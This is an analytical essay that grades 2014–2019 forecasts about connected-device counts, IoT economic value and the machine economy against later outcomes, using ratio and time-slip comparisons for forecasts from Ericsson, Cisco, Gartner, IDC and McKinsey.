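# How well did the 2014 to 2019 forecasts about connected devices, blockchains and machine commerce age?

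## What was predicted and how a prediction can be graded

Between 2014 and 2019, research firms, consultancies and technology companies published many forecasts about connected objects, shared digital records and automatic contracts. They predicted tens of billions of connected objects by 2020, trillions of dollars of benefit from them, business agreements that ran as software, and machines that bought and sold without people. Most of the target dates have passed, so anyone can compare the forecasts with the outcomes. The comparison takes some care because the forecasters often made different kinds of claims.

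### The technologies and the idea that joined them

The Internet of Things (IoT) refers to physical objects with sensors or controls that exchange data over a network. One example is an electricity meter that sends its own readings to the supplier. Each object is called a connected device, but people who count these devices disagree on whether to include phones, computers and simple sensors.

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep in matching copies, agreeing on each addition by a fixed procedure. Suppose the garages in a town keep cars' service histories this way. When one garage replaces a car's brakes, it sends the entry to the others, whose computers check it and add it to their copies. If that garage later takes 40,000 miles off the recorded mileage in its own copy, the copy will no longer match the rest and the others will reject it. The procedure cannot catch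 a mileage that the mechanic originally entered wrongly. Bitcoin, the digital currency, runs on a blockchain that anyone may join. A shared business ledger is a blockchain that is open only to approved companies, which use it to keep common records.

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that moves assets or records when set conditions hold. In flight-delay insurance, for example, the insurer places the payout under the program's control. When a data feed reports that the plane landed three hours late, the program sends the money to the passenger, who never files a claim. The name slightly overstates the program's abilities, which are comparable to a vending machine's.

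Forecasters predicted that connected devices and blockchains would lead to a machine economy, in which devices and software trade with one another on their own account. They reasoned that among tens of billions of devices, many would have something to sell, such as spare electricity or computing time, and many would need to buy something, such as a refill or a repair. The payments would be too small and too frequent for a person to approve each one. A blockchain would let devices with different owners keep a shared record of transactions, and smart contracts would release the money. IBM argued for this economy in *Device democracy*, a report based on a 2014 study, and the news site IBTimes wrote of a "machine to machine economy" in *Blockchain design is evolving to power the new 'economy of things'*. The research firm Gartner's *Top 10 Strategic Predictions for 2015 and Beyond* described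 refrigerators ordering groceries, robots collecting them and drones delivering them to the door. The basic event in such an economy is the machine purchase, a purchase that no person approves at the moment of buying.

### Who made the forecasts and who paid for them

Gartner makes most of its money from subscriptions. Its *Form 10-K* for 2019, an annual filing required by US regulators, states that clients, who included both users and providers of technology, normally signed up for at least twelve months of access to reports and analysts. The rest of its revenue came from conferences and consulting. Gartner's *2025 Annual Report* gives revenue of $6.5 billion, including $5.1 billion from research, $645 million from conferences and $552 million from consulting.

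Gartner told shareholders that technology vendors made up a little under a quarter of the value of its contracts in 2024, so vendor money can explain only a small part of any optimism in its forecasts. Most of the money comes from organisations that buy technology, and they lose money when a forecast is bad. But those buyers pay for help with changes that feel urgent, so Gartner would have less to sell them if it predicted little change. The way Gartner chose its predictions for 2015 probably mattered as well. Its analysts proposed more than 160, and Gartner's criteria for choosing the final ten included relevance, impact and "audience appeal". Predictions chosen this way will tend to be bolder than the rejected ones, even if every analyst is honest.

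IDC, a rival research firm, is more open about selling to vendors. It offers research to technology suppliers, buyers and investors, according to *Identify Opportunities and Make Informed Decisions*. *Compelling, Flexible Content with Analyst Insights* also offers vendors licences to distribute IDC's reports, and white papers with custom analyst commentary, as marketing material to move customers "along the buying cycle". For some of these papers, IDC interviews the vendor's customers and calculates their return on the vendor's product. Readers therefore often see IDC's numbers in brochures, where the vendor has chosen which ones to include, though this doesn't make IDC's market forecasts wrong.

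McKinsey sells advice to executives and publishes long, free studies that display its expertise. IBM, Cisco and Ericsson had the most obvious commercial interest, because they sold the products and services whose growth they were forecasting. Cisco and Ericsson make network equipment, and both forecast 50 billion connected devices by 2020, according to RCR Wireless' *50B IoT devices connected by 2020*. IBM's 2016 report on banks, *Leading the pack in blockchain banking*, begins with a page headed "How IBM can help", which offers the company's blockchain consulting.

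The World Economic Forum is a not-for-profit foundation that runs the yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos. Its *Financial statements* (2026) list membership, partnership and registration fees among its income. According to Swissinfo's *Ten key aspects of WEF*, its partners include about 100 large multinationals. By June 2023 the Forum counted 845 partnerships. Many of the companies that fund it had products to promote, although the Forum itself did not.

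These organisations also relied on one another. Gartner's predictions for 2015 appeared in a Cisco-branded newsletter, in which Gartner cited its own forecast of more than 26 billion connected devices by 2020 and added that a recent Cisco press release "reinforced" it. Similar numbers from the two companies were therefore not fully independent estimates.

### What clients did with the numbers

Gartner told its clients to use the predictions as "planning assumptions on which to base your strategic plans", meaning things a company takes as given when it budgets and hires. It also cautioned them to watch "near-term flags", early signs that a prediction was on or off course, and to treat distant dates as less probable than close ones. Gartner gave the same advice with its predictions for 2019, again calling them planning assumptions, and McCartney (2023) repeated most of it in *Gartner's Top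 Strategic Predictions for 2024 and Beyond*.

The cautions protected clients less than they seem to. Gartner's list of ten predictions for 2015 dates each one but gives no probabilities, so a client could not tell how much less to believe the distant ones. The flags also varied in quality. One prediction was that mobile digital assistants would carry out more than $2 billion of online shopping entirely by themselves by the end of 2016. Gartner based that figure on the assumption that 2.5% of mobile users would trust an assistant with $50 a year, which implies 40 million people out of 1.6 billion. Its first flag was that assistants would be filling in names, addresses and card details by the end of 2015, which a client could check a year ahead. Its second was that 2.5% of mobile users would trust assistants with $50 a year by 2016, which restated the forecast in different units and fell due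 at about the same time.

### Four kinds of statement

Journalists and marketing departments used "forecast" for at least four kinds of claim, and evidence that would disprove one kind may have no bearing on another.

The forecast of $2 billion in shopping is a dated quantity, with an amount, a thing to count and a deadline. A total below $2 billion at the deadline counts against it. Only the analysis under the headline makes clear that the $2 billion is a yearly rate and not a running total. A grader also has to decide what "exclusively" by an assistant rules out. An order that a person confirms by tapping a button is not a machine purchase.

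An estimate of potential value is much harder to refute. Potential value is the benefit that a technology could bring to everyone, including benefits nobody pays for. If connected traffic lights save a driver five minutes a day, an analyst can price those minutes and add them to the total, even though no company charges for them. Sales figures therefore can't confirm or refute such an estimate. The fair test is to measure the benefit again at the target date by the same method and see whether the result lies inside the original range. Usually the original forecaster does this, as when *The Internet of Things* (Patel, Chui and Collins, 2021) revisited McKinsey's 2015 estimate. The word "could" also makes an estimate harder to refute, because a forecaster who wrote that a technology could be worth a trillion dollars can always reply that it may yet reach that value.

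Some predictions came from surveys of companies' intentions. For its 2016 report, IBM had the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, question 200 banks in 16 countries. Of these, 15% expected to have blockchains in commercial production and at scale in 2017, another 51% in 2018 and the remaining 34% in 2020. The shares add up to 100%, so either every bank in the sample had a date in mind or IBM left out those that had none. As a report of intentions, this could be accurate even if no bank launched anything. Only a biased sample or insincere answers would count against it. To test it as a forecast, someone would have to go back to the same banks and count how many launched when they expected to. If 6 of the 30 banks behind the 15% had launched in 2017, a fifth of that group would have done what it intended.

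The press blurred that distinction within a day. On 28 September 2016, Reuters ran a story by Kelly (2016), *Banks adopting blockchain 'dramatically faster' than expected*. Its first sentence correctly described banks as "intending" to launch, but the headline described them as already adopting the technology. *Fortune* went further the same day with a story by Shen (2016), *Blockchain Will Be Used By 15% of Big Banks By 2017*. That headline changed "expect" to "will", a sample of banks of several sizes to "big banks", and "in 2017" to "by 2017", which on a strict reading left three months. IBM blurred the distinction too, since its own recommendations refer to the 15% as banks that "have already started".

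Surveys of expert opinion, such as the World Economic Forum's 2015 survey of technology executives and experts, are also hard to grade. If 60% of respondents expect an event by 2025 and it does not happen, those respondents were wrong, but the published statement that 60% expected it remains true. The share of experts who expect an event also differs from the probability they assign to it. If every expert put the chance at 55% and the survey asked for a yes or a no, all of them might answer yes, and the published figure would be 100%. A grader can treat the date that the majority accepted as the forecast, and count it as wrong if the event has not happened by then.

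### How to grade a forecast

Forecasters who state probabilities can be right even when an event they called likely doesn't happen, as long as about 70% of the events they call 70% likely do happen. Without probabilities, a grader can check only the predicted size and date.

Either comparison first requires a resolution rule, which is a statement, fixed in advance, of what evidence makes the forecast true or false. The rule specifies the unit, the place, the date and the source of the count. For an old forecast, the grader must fix the rule before looking up the outcome and should use the forecaster's own definition wherever one exists. A later count by the same firm using the same definition is better evidence than a rival's count, which may cover different objects.

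The size comparison is the outcome at the target date divided by the forecast. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exact, 0.5 means half the predicted amount arrived, and anything above 1 means the forecast was too low. If the forecast was a range, an outcome inside it counts as a hit, and an outcome outside it is divided by the nearer end of the range. The date comparison, called the slip, is the number of years between the date forecast for an event and the date it happened or is now expected.

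Both are necessary, because the same shortfall can mean a short delay or a very long one. If a quantity grows by a steady fraction *g* each year, then

slip = ln(1 / ratio) / ln(1 + *g*).

A forecast with a ratio of 0.5 on its target date comes true about 2.6 years late at 30% annual growth and 7.3 years late at 10%. If growth has stopped, the forecast never comes true.

Suppose a research firm made three forecasts in 2015 about connected door locks in some country. The resolution rule for the number of locks is to use the national statistics office's count of home locks in use that open by a network signal.

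| Invented forecast from 2015 | What happened | Ratio | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million connected locks in homes at the end of 2020 | 4 million at the end of 2020, 10 million at the end of 2023 | 0.4 | 3 years |
| The building code will require connected locks in new homes by 2018 | No such requirement by December 2026 | None, because this is an event and not an amount | At least 8 years |
| Connected locks will create $500 million of value in 2020 | $100 million of lock sales, $150 million of subscription fees, and $300 million of avoided thefts by insurers' estimate | 0.2, 0.5 or 1.1 | No grade |

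The firm was badly wrong about the number of locks in 2020 but only moderately wrong about the trend, since the count grew by about 36% a year and reached the forecast number three years late. The building code prediction has not come true yet, so we can give only a minimum for its delay, which rises every year.

This method cannot grade the forecast of value, because the firm never defined "value". Counting sales alone gives a ratio of 0.2. Adding subscription fees raises it to 0.5, and adding avoided thefts raises it to 1.1, so the forecast is either a bad miss or a slight underestimate, depending on the definition. A grader who picks the definition after seeing the figures is also picking the grade. The tally should therefore list such forecasts as "cannot be graded". Counting them as failures would be unfair to the forecaster, and dropping them would hide how many forecasts nobody could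 ever have checked.

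## How many devices would be connected

Nearly all forecasts of the number of connected devices name an amount and a year, but they are still hard to grade because research firms disagreed even about how many devices already existed. In 2016 Gartner counted 6.4 billion, IDC 9 billion and IHS 17.6 billion, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Popular Internet of Things Forecast of 50 Billion Devices by 2020* (2016). A forecast of 17 billion for that year would have been close to IHS's count but nearly three times Gartner's.

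### What counts as one device

IHS included phones, tablets and computers, while Gartner and IDC left them out. Including them can nearly double a count. IoT Analytics, a German research firm, estimated in *State of the IoT 2020* (2020) that 21.7 billion devices would be active worldwide at the end of that year, or 11.7 billion excluding phones and computers.

Counts that leave out phones still differ. ABI Research, which also tracks the market, put the number of IoT devices at the end of 2020 at 6.6 billion, a little over half of IoT Analytics' figure. Such counts can differ in how they treat simple sensors. Many sensors don't connect to the internet themselves but send their readings to a gateway, which forwards data from many small devices over a single connection. In *Ericsson slashes cellular IoT device forecast by 20 billion*, Hunn estimated in 2016 that about 600 million new gateways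 on mobile networks would each serve 30 to 50 sensors by 2020, much as a connected car already did. Counting the sensors instead of the gateways would raise the total from 0.6 billion devices to between 18 and 30 billion.

Firms estimate the number of connected devices from sales rather than counting them directly. According to IEEE Spectrum, a firm usually collects yearly sales figures from manufacturers, subtracts a percentage for devices that owners replace or throw away, and adds the rest to the totals from earlier years. The result is the number of devices that could be online. Bill Morelli of IHS thought that people switched on about 90% of communications devices, but that perhaps only half of cars and accessories ever connected. Gartner (2013) called products whose connection nobody uses "ghost" devices and expected them to be common.

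### Where 50 billion came from

The most famous forecast, 50 billion connected devices by 2020, came from Ericsson. One of its managers told IoT Global Network (2013) that the company came up with it during a 2009 strategy review, when it decided to enter the business of connecting machines. Hans Vestberg, then chief executive, presented the 50 billion figure to the telecoms industry in a February 2010 speech, summarised in Ericsson's *Transformation of people, business and society through broadband* (2010). Two months later he repeated it to shareholders and gave 2020 as the date, according to Ericsson's *CEO to shareholders* (2010). The total covered anything with a connection, including laptops and phones.

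Ericsson supported its forecast in *More than 50 billion connected devices* (2011) with some figures for 2020. It expected 3 billion subscribers with money to spend on connected services, 1.5 billion vehicles, and 3 billion electricity, water and gas meters. Customers in mature markets would typically own 5 to 10 devices each. If all 3 billion subscribers owned that many, and every vehicle and meter was online, the total would be between 19.5 and 34.5 billion. The remaining 15 to 30 billion, roughly, would have to come from everything else. To account for these, Ericsson offered only the 100 billion processors it expected manufacturers to have shipped by 2020, and it didn't estimate how many of them would be in use and online.

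Cisco's version came from its chief futurist, Dave Evans. In a white paper called *The Internet of Things*, Evans (2011) predicted 25 billion devices by 2015 and 50 billion by 2020. He described his method as taking an estimate of 500 million devices in 2003 and applying a finding by researchers in China that the internet doubles in size every 5.32 years. The number of devices in year *t* would then be

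*N*(*t*) = 0.5 billion × 2^((*t* − 2003) / 5.32).

This formula gives 1.2 billion devices for 2010 and 4.6 billion for 2020, about a tenth of the numbers Evans published. He cited Cisco's own estimate for his 2010 figure of 12.5 billion and attributed it to the explosive growth of smartphones and tablets. His two forecasts are that figure doubled by 2015 and doubled again by 2020.

Evans's doubling time was reasonable, but his forecast was too high mainly because he started from too high a figure. Cisco (2013) later estimated that about 10 billion things were connected at that time, fewer than Evans had given for 2010. If Evans had started from 10 billion in 2013 and doubled it every 5.32 years, he would have predicted about 25 billion for 2020, which would have been roughly right.

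### A vision or a forecast

For several years Ericsson grew more confident. In February 2011 the company said that 50 billion by 2020 was within reach and that the world might exceed it, according to Converge Digest's *Ericsson Raises Target* (2011). That month it also launched a service for connecting machines, which it advertised as paving the way for "50 billion connected devices in 2020". A year later Vestberg suggested the total could be reached sooner than expected, according to The Nation's *Ericsson keynote at Mobile World Congress offers business and technology innovation* (2012). In March 2015 Ericsson's chief technology officer and a colleague still had the number on a slide, in Ewaldsson and Pellbäck Scharp's *Ict transformtion & the networked society* (2015). On 11 November 2015 The Register (2015) placed Cisco and Ericsson in "the Church of 50-billion-things".

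A week later, slides from Ericsson (2015) gave a total of 28 billion for 2021. The company did little to publicise the change. Hunn, one of the few people to analyse it, noticed that Ericsson had cut its 2020 forecast for IoT devices with their own mobile connection from about 20 billion to just over 1 billion. This mattered to mobile operators, because by his account most of them hoped to earn around a dollar a month from each device. Yet even Hunn believed that the 50 billion headline forecast still stood, so a manager looking for a number to put in a presentation was unlikely to notice that it had changed.

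By 2016, Evans, who had left Cisco, had lowered his 2020 forecast to 30 billion. He told IEEE Spectrum that people "latch onto numbers that seem really hard to fathom". That is probably part of why the 50 billion figure became popular, but it was also useful to people with something to sell and appeared to have two large companies behind it. Its meaning also changed. IoT Analytics' *State of IoT 2025* (2025) described 50 billion as an early expectation for IoT devices on mobile networks alone, though Ericsson had meant every kind of device on every kind of connection.

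For *Why was the IoT vision so drastically wrong?* (2020), the journalist Steve Rogerson asked Cisco and Ericsson what had gone wrong. Cisco did not reply. Ericsson's Stephen Carson said that the 2010 figure had been a vision and not a prediction, and that the company's real predictions, which began in 2015, had been basically right. He also said that the vision had assumed about ten devices for nearly everyone, which had not happened in Africa and other less developed places.

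Ericsson used the word "vision" in both of its 2010 announcements, which gives Carson some support. But it also gave a number and a year, published the arithmetic behind the number, and said the world might reach it early or exceed it, as one would with a forecast. The explanation about Africa doesn't fit that arithmetic well either, because in 2011 Ericsson had applied its 5 to 10 devices only to customers in mature markets. It seems fair to grade the 50 billion as a specific number for a specific year. Carson's defence wouldn't help Cisco, since Evans wrote that Cisco "predicts" 50 billion.

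### The rival forecasts

IBM went much further, forecasting in 2012 that there would be 1 trillion connected devices by 2015, according to IEEE Spectrum. Gartner's December 2013 forecast was among the more cautious, at 26 billion, excluding another 7.3 billion phones, tablets and PCs. Gartner then lowered the number three times, to 25.0 billion (Gartner, 2014), 20.8 billion (Gartner, 2015) and 20.4 billion (Gartner, 2017).

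The largest of these cuts may partly reflect a change in what Gartner counted. Its 2014 table had a separate row for cars, with 3.5 billion automotive things in 2020. That is more than twice the number of vehicles Ericsson expected to exist, so Gartner was presumably counting several things in each car. A year later, the automotive row was gone and the total was 4.2 billion lower. Gartner may have lowered its expectations for cars, or it may have stopped counting their parts.

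Other firms' forecasts fell in between. ABI Research's *The Internet of Things Will Drive Wireless Connected Devices to 40.9 Billion* (2014) included phones and computers in its total for 2020 but excluded wired devices. IDC expected 28.1 billion by 2020, excluding phones, as IEEE Spectrum reported in 2016. In late 2016, Juniper Research predicted more than 46 billion "devices, sensors and actuators" (parts that move or switch something) by 2021, according to i-SCOOP. In the 2016 edition of its internet traffic forecast, Cisco expected 26.3 billion devices and connections in 2020, including phones and PCs. That was little more than half of what Evans had predicted on Cisco's behalf.

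Most forecasts for 2025 were lower than those for earlier dates. In about 2018 GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade body, predicted 25.2 billion IoT connections by 2025 in *IoT: the next wave of connectivity and services*. By June 2020 its forecast had fallen to 24.6 billion, and its *IoT Connections Forecast* (2020) cut this to 24.0 billion because of the pandemic. IoT Analytics, by contrast, predicted 21.5 billion in 2018 and raised its forecast to 30.9 billion in 2020.

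### What arrived

IoT Analytics' 2020 total of 21.7 billion devices, including phones, has some support from Ericsson. Carson reached 22.9 billion by adding 8.7 billion subscriptions, 1.7 billion machines on mobile networks and 12.5 billion other connections. The connectivity company Eseye had publicised a count of only about 9 billion, but Carson objected that this covered only the subscriptions. IoT Analytics seems to have later lowered its 2020 count of IoT devices slightly from 11.7 billion. The following year it announced 9% growth to 12.3 billion, which implies 11.3 billion for 2020.

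Three counts of connected devices at the end of 2025, all excluding phones, are close together. IoT Analytics gives 21.1 billion in *State of Enterprise IoT* (2026), Transforma Insights gives almost exactly the same total in *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (2026), and Ericsson gives 22.3 billion. Counts of the devices on mobile networks vary much more. Transforma counts 2.4 billion and Ericsson 4.5 billion. The research firm Berg Insight counts 4.2 billion, according to Advanced Television's *Cellular IoT connectivity revenues at €14.5bn in 2025* (2026). IoT Analytics puts the mobile share of its total at 22%, or about 4.6 billion. Its total matches Transforma's partly by luck, because Transforma counts some 2 billion fewer devices on mobile networks and about 2 billion more elsewhere.

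Counts published in 2026 run only to the end of 2025. IoT Analytics projects growth of about 13% a year after that, which would mean roughly 24 billion devices at the end of 2026. It expects 39 billion in 2030 and more than 50 billion by 2035.

The table compares the forecasts with IoT Analytics' counts, except for 2015, where the outcome is Cisco's own figure of 16.3 billion, which includes phones. In each ratio, the forecast and the outcome either both include phones and computers or both exclude them. Slips are measured from the end of the target year and rounded to whole years. For dates after 2020, they are calculated on the assumption that phones and computers stayed at 10 billion, because IoT Analytics called that market nearly saturated. For dates after 2025, they also rely on IoT Analytics' projections.

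| Forecaster and year made | Forecast | Phones and computers | Ratio | Slip in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson, 2010 | 50 billion by 2020 | Included | 0.43 | 10 |
| Evans at Cisco, 2011 | 25 billion by 2015 | Included | 0.65 | 7 |
| Evans at Cisco, 2011 | 50 billion by 2020 | Included | 0.43 | 10 |
| IBM, 2012, in IEEE Spectrum | 1 trillion by 2015 | Not stated | 0.02 | Over 10, still open |
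| Gartner, 2013 | 26 billion by 2020 | Left out | 0.45 | 7 |
| ABI Research, 2014 | 40.9 billion by 2020, wireless only | Included | 0.53 | 8 |
| Gartner, 2014 | 25.0 billion by 2020 | Left out | 0.47 | 6 |
| Gartner, 2015 | 20.8 billion by 2020 | Left out | 0.56 | 5 |
| Ericsson, 2015 | 28 billion by 2021 | Included | 0.80 | 3 |
| Cisco, 2016 | 26.3 billion by 2020 | Included | 0.83 | 3 |
| IDC, 2016, in IEEE Spectrum | 28.1 billion by 2020 | Left out | 0.42 | 7 |
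| Juniper, 2016, in i-SCOOP | 46 billion by 2021, with sensors | Left out | 0.27 | 12 |
| Gartner, 2017 | 20.4 billion by 2020 | Left out | 0.57 | 5 |
| GSMA Intelligence, about 2018 | 25.2 billion by 2025 | Left out | 0.84 | 1 |
| IoT Analytics, 2018 | 21.5 billion by 2025 | Left out | 0.98 | 0 |
| GSMA Intelligence, 2020 | 24.0 billion by 2025 | Left out | 0.88 | 1 |
| IoT Analytics, 2020 | 30.9 billion by 2025 | Left out | 0.68 | 3 |

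All seventeen forecasts were too high. Four came from Gartner and the firms read one another's work, so the forecasts were not independent, but unbiased measurement errors should still have produced a few underestimates.

Some of the grades are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. Juniper's is probably too harsh, because its forecast included sensors and actuators and so covered more than IoT Analytics' count. ABI's is a little generous, because the outcome includes wired devices and the forecast did not. ABI's own later count can't be used to correct this, because ABI must have changed what it was counting. It reported 6.6 billion IoT devices for 2020, but in 2014 it counted 16 billion wireless devices, of which 56%, or 9 billion, were something other than phones, PCs and similar "hubs". The estimate that the 50 billion forecast will come true ten years late also depends on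 the projection used. Transforma expects slower growth, to 48 billion IoT devices in 2035, and on its numbers the world reaches 50 billion devices of all kinds in about 2033.

Gartner's forecast of 20.4 billion connected devices in 2020 looks almost exactly right or far too high depending on which devices are counted. The forecast excluded phones and computers. On that definition, the outcome was 11.7 billion, or 0.57 times the forecast. With ABI's count of 6.6 billion, the ratio drops to 0.32. A count of 21.7 billion gives a ratio of 1.06, but it includes phones and computers.

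Ghost devices probably don't explain why Gartner's 2013 forecast was too high, even though it was for units "installed" and not units online. The forecast would have been correct if 26 billion things had been installed and only 11.7 billion of them were active. But then 55% of installed things would have been ghosts, a larger share than Morelli guessed even for cars.

### Whether later forecasts did better

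The seven forecasts made by 2014 have a median ratio of 0.45, and the ten made from 2015 onwards have a median of 0.74. Most of the improvement comes from the four forecasts for 2025. The later forecasts for 2020 and 2021 have a median of only 0.57, and the 2016 forecasts from IDC and Juniper were less accurate than Ericsson's from 2010.

Ericsson's own record after 2015 is better, though Carson's description of it as "basically right" is a little generous. Its forecast of total connected devices in 2021 was about 25% too high. It also predicted that more than 15 billion of those devices would be machines and consumer electronics. GSMA Intelligence's *IoT market update* later put IoT connections in 2021 at 15.1 billion, which would make that prediction correct, but IoT Analytics' figure of 12.3 billion is 82% of 15 billion.

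Shorter-range forecasts were only slightly more accurate. The eight that looked about five years ahead or less have a median ratio of 0.57, against 0.53 for the nine that looked further. IBM's forecast of a trillion, the least accurate of all, was made only three years before its target date. Gartner's forecasts are the easiest to compare because they all covered the same year and excluded phones. Between December 2013 and February 2017, the time remaining fell from seven years to four, but Gartner's overestimate fell only from 14.3 billion to 8.7 billion.

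Gartner's error was in the growth rate. Unlike Evans, it did not start from an inflated figure. Its estimate for 2016 was 6.4 billion in both its 2015 and 2017 forecasts, the lowest of the three estimates that IEEE Spectrum collected. Reaching Gartner's forecast of 20.4 billion in 2020 would have required growth of 34% a year. Growth from 6.4 billion to IoT Analytics' 2020 figure of 11.7 billion was only 16% a year. Each year's estimate could look reasonable while the expected period of rapid growth moved slightly later.

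GSMA Intelligence assumed growth of about 19% a year from 2017 and came much closer. IoT Analytics did worse, despite having newer information. In 2020 it raised its forecast for 2025, citing a boom in China, the spread of fitness trackers and smart speakers, and low-power networks that had grown from 10 million connections to 423 million in five years. These changes had all happened, but the new forecast required growth of 21% a year until 2025, and the firm's own counts show about 12.5%. In 2025, the total was heading for slightly less than the firm had forecast a year earlier, which IoT Analytics blamed on postponed investment and weak demand in China.

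## What connected devices would be worth

Some forecasts estimated what buyers would pay for connected devices and the services around them, while others estimated what everyone would gain from using them. In June 2015 IDC forecast payments of $1.7 trillion in 2020. The same month, McKinsey put the gains at $3.9 trillion to $11.1 trillion a year by 2025.

### How McKinsey built its estimate

McKinsey's 2015 study, *Mapping the value beyond the hype*, did not start from a number of devices. Its analysts looked at more than 150 uses, according to the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, and sorted them into nine settings such as homes, factories and vehicles. For each use in each setting they multiplied three numbers:

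value = adoption × impact × scale.

Patel and colleagues, who used the same method for McKinsey's 2021 review, define the terms. Adoption is the fraction of potential users who have put the system into full operation, so a company that is only testing it counts as a non-user. Impact is how much the system changes a cost or a revenue. Scale is the size of that cost or revenue, which depends on things like the oil price or the daily cost of a hospital bed. The review took its figures for adoption and impact from the collective judgement of experts in each field.

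In an invented example, a country's factories spend $20 billion a year on repairs, and a sensor can warn them before a worn bearing breaks. Experts think that 25% to 50% of the factories will use such sensors, and that the sensors will cut a user's repair bill by 10% to 20%. The low estimate of the savings is 0.25 × 0.10 × $20 billion, or $0.5 billion a year. The high estimate is 0.50 × 0.20 × $20 billion, or $2 billion a year. Each fraction is uncertain by a factor of two, so the high estimate is four times the low one.

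The totals are estimates of potential value, not of sales or GDP, and McKinsey did not adjust them for risk or profitability. A system that saved a factory $1 million a year would apparently add $1 million to the total even if it cost more than that to run.

Some readers treated the top of the range as the forecast. The GSMA described McKinsey as "valuing the economic impact of the IoT at $11 trillion by 2025" and gave the range only afterwards.

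### What McKinsey found in 2021

In the review, Patel and colleagues lowered nearly all the estimates. They cut the range for 2025 to $2.8–6.3 trillion. The 2015 estimate for 2020 was $1.1–3.6 trillion, which they cut to $0.74–1.6 trillion. The table gives both sets of estimates by setting, in billions of dollars a year.

| Setting | 2020, as estimated in 2015 | 2020, as estimated in 2021 | 2025, as estimated in 2015 | 2025, as estimated in 2021 |
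|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories, farms and hospitals | 350–1,075 | 140–360 | 1,200–3,700 | 690–1,750 |
| Health devices on or in the body | 60–540 | 120–280 | 170–1,590 | 350–780 |
| Mines, oil fields and building sites | 100–180 | 40–130 | 160–920 | 220–790 |
| Cities | 120–730 | 160–290 | 930–1,700 | 470–840 |
| Shops, banks and arenas | 90–250 | 50–110 | 420–1,200 | 310–610 |
| Routes between cities | 160–240 | 50–100 | 550–850 | 200–430 |
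| Homes | 60–100 | 90–160 | 200–350 | 280–520 |
| Vehicles | 130–460 | 70–120 | 210–740 | 210–340 |
| Offices | 20–50 | 10–40 | 60–140 | 90–230 |

Homes were the only setting where McKinsey raised its estimates for both 2020 and 2025. The share of households in developed countries with robot vacuum cleaners and similar machines had risen from 3% to 10%, and voice assistants had also become popular. In vehicles, even the top of the new range for 2020 was below the bottom of the old one, because self-driving had proved harder than McKinsey expected, for both technical and regulatory reasons. Factories, a setting in which McKinsey includes farms and hospitals, accounted for about 40% of the cut in the 2025 maximum, more than any other setting.

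McKinsey's main mistake, by its own account, was to expect too many users. Patel and colleagues attributed 75% of the cut to slower adoption and 25% to smaller effects per user, after setting aside changes in scale such as lower growth in mining. Those shares come to roughly $3.6 trillion and $1.2 trillion.

### Whether anyone captured $1.6 trillion

Patel and colleagues use the top of their range for 2020, $1.6 trillion, as the value the world had "captured" by the end of that year, and they place it in the lower part of the 2015 range. They also say that the IoT generated about $360 billion in factories in 2020, which is the top of a range that starts at $140 billion. Unless they say otherwise, the percentages in the review also refer to the maximum estimates, so this may simply have been their usual practice.

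Another passage in the review gives the value generated in 2020 as $1.3 trillion. McKinsey's *IoT value set to accelerate through 2030*, an article based on the review, gives $1.6 trillion in a nearly identical sentence. The lower number may be left over from an earlier draft.

Whether the 2015 forecast for 2020 held up depends on which estimate is used. Both $1.6 trillion and $1.3 trillion fall inside the forecast range, and the midpoint of the new range, $1.17 trillion, only just does. The low estimate of $0.74 trillion falls outside, with a ratio of 0.67. All of these figures come from multiplying experts' estimates of adoption and impact by a baseline, not from adding up savings in company accounts, as the word "captured" suggests. McKinsey assessed its own forecast with the model that had produced it, so the result is not an independent check.

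### Why factories got stuck

The most striking evidence of slow adoption is that about 70% of manufacturers had not moved beyond pilots, which are small trials on a few machines or at one site. McKinsey's method doesn't count pilots, so a manufacturer could spend years and a good deal of money on the technology and add nothing to the total. Patel and colleagues took the 70% figure from a January 2020 article, so the pandemic can't explain it.

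They also cite a 2019 Microsoft report, which found that a third of uses fail at the pilot stage. This is compatible with the previous figure, though it sounds much milder, because it is a share of uses rather than of manufacturers. A manufacturer can run a successful trial without ever extending it to its other plants.

A pilot avoids most of the work that makes a full system expensive. Between 80% and 90% of installations go into existing sites, where machines of different ages and makes record data in different formats. Installers have to fit sensors to the old machines without stopping production for long, then connect the sensors to the company's existing software. Almost every large installation needs custom work, and costs often turn out higher than expected from the pilot. McKinsey estimated in 2015 that 62% of the potential value depended on systems being able to exchange data, so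 it knew about this obstacle when it made the forecast.

Some factories did benefit from connected devices. Schneider Electric's 50-year-old plant at Le Vaudreuil in France saved 10% on energy with connected sensors. It also used augmented reality, which overlays information on a worker's view of a machine, to cut diagnosis and repair time by 20%.

Patel and colleagues concluded that the technology was good enough and that the companies were at fault, mostly for treating the IoT as an IT department project instead of reorganising their work around it. This may well be true, but it is also a convenient diagnosis for a consultancy whose IoT practice had served more than 350 large clients. A simpler explanation is that many manufacturers ran a trial and decided that extending it to the whole plant wasn't worth the cost. McKinsey's survey of more than 400 industry experts and business leaders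 counts somewhat against this, since it found that customers saw real value in the technology. But customers can see value in a system and still think it costs too much, and McKinsey's estimates can't separate the two because they leave out profitability.

### What buyers spent

In 2013, IDC forecast that global revenue from the Internet of Things would reach $8.9 trillion in 2020, according to THE Journal's *Internet of Things Heading Toward $1.7 Trillion by 2020* (2015). Two years later it cut the figure by four fifths, to $1.7 trillion. A cut that large probably reflects a change in how IDC counted revenue as well as lower expectations.

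The new forecast from IDC (2015) started from $655.8 billion in 2014 and assumed growth of 16.9% a year. Modules and sensors would make up 31.8% of the $1.7 trillion, and connections and IT services much of the rest. IDC defined the IoT as a network of identifiable objects that communicate over internet connections "without human interaction", as Eddy (2015) reported in *Internet of Things Spending to Hit $1.7 Trillion by 2020*. In January 2017, IDC's *Internet of Things Spending Forecast to Reach 17.9% Growth in 2016* (2017) lowered the forecast for 2020 again, to $1.29 trillion.

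In June 2020 IDC estimated that year's spending at $742 billion, according to Help Net Security's *Global IoT spending dropping significantly in 2020*. That is 44% of the 2015 forecast and 58% of the 2017 forecast. The pandemic explains very little of the gap. IDC expected spending to grow 14.9% in 2020 before the pandemic and 8.2% after it began, a difference of about $46 billion.

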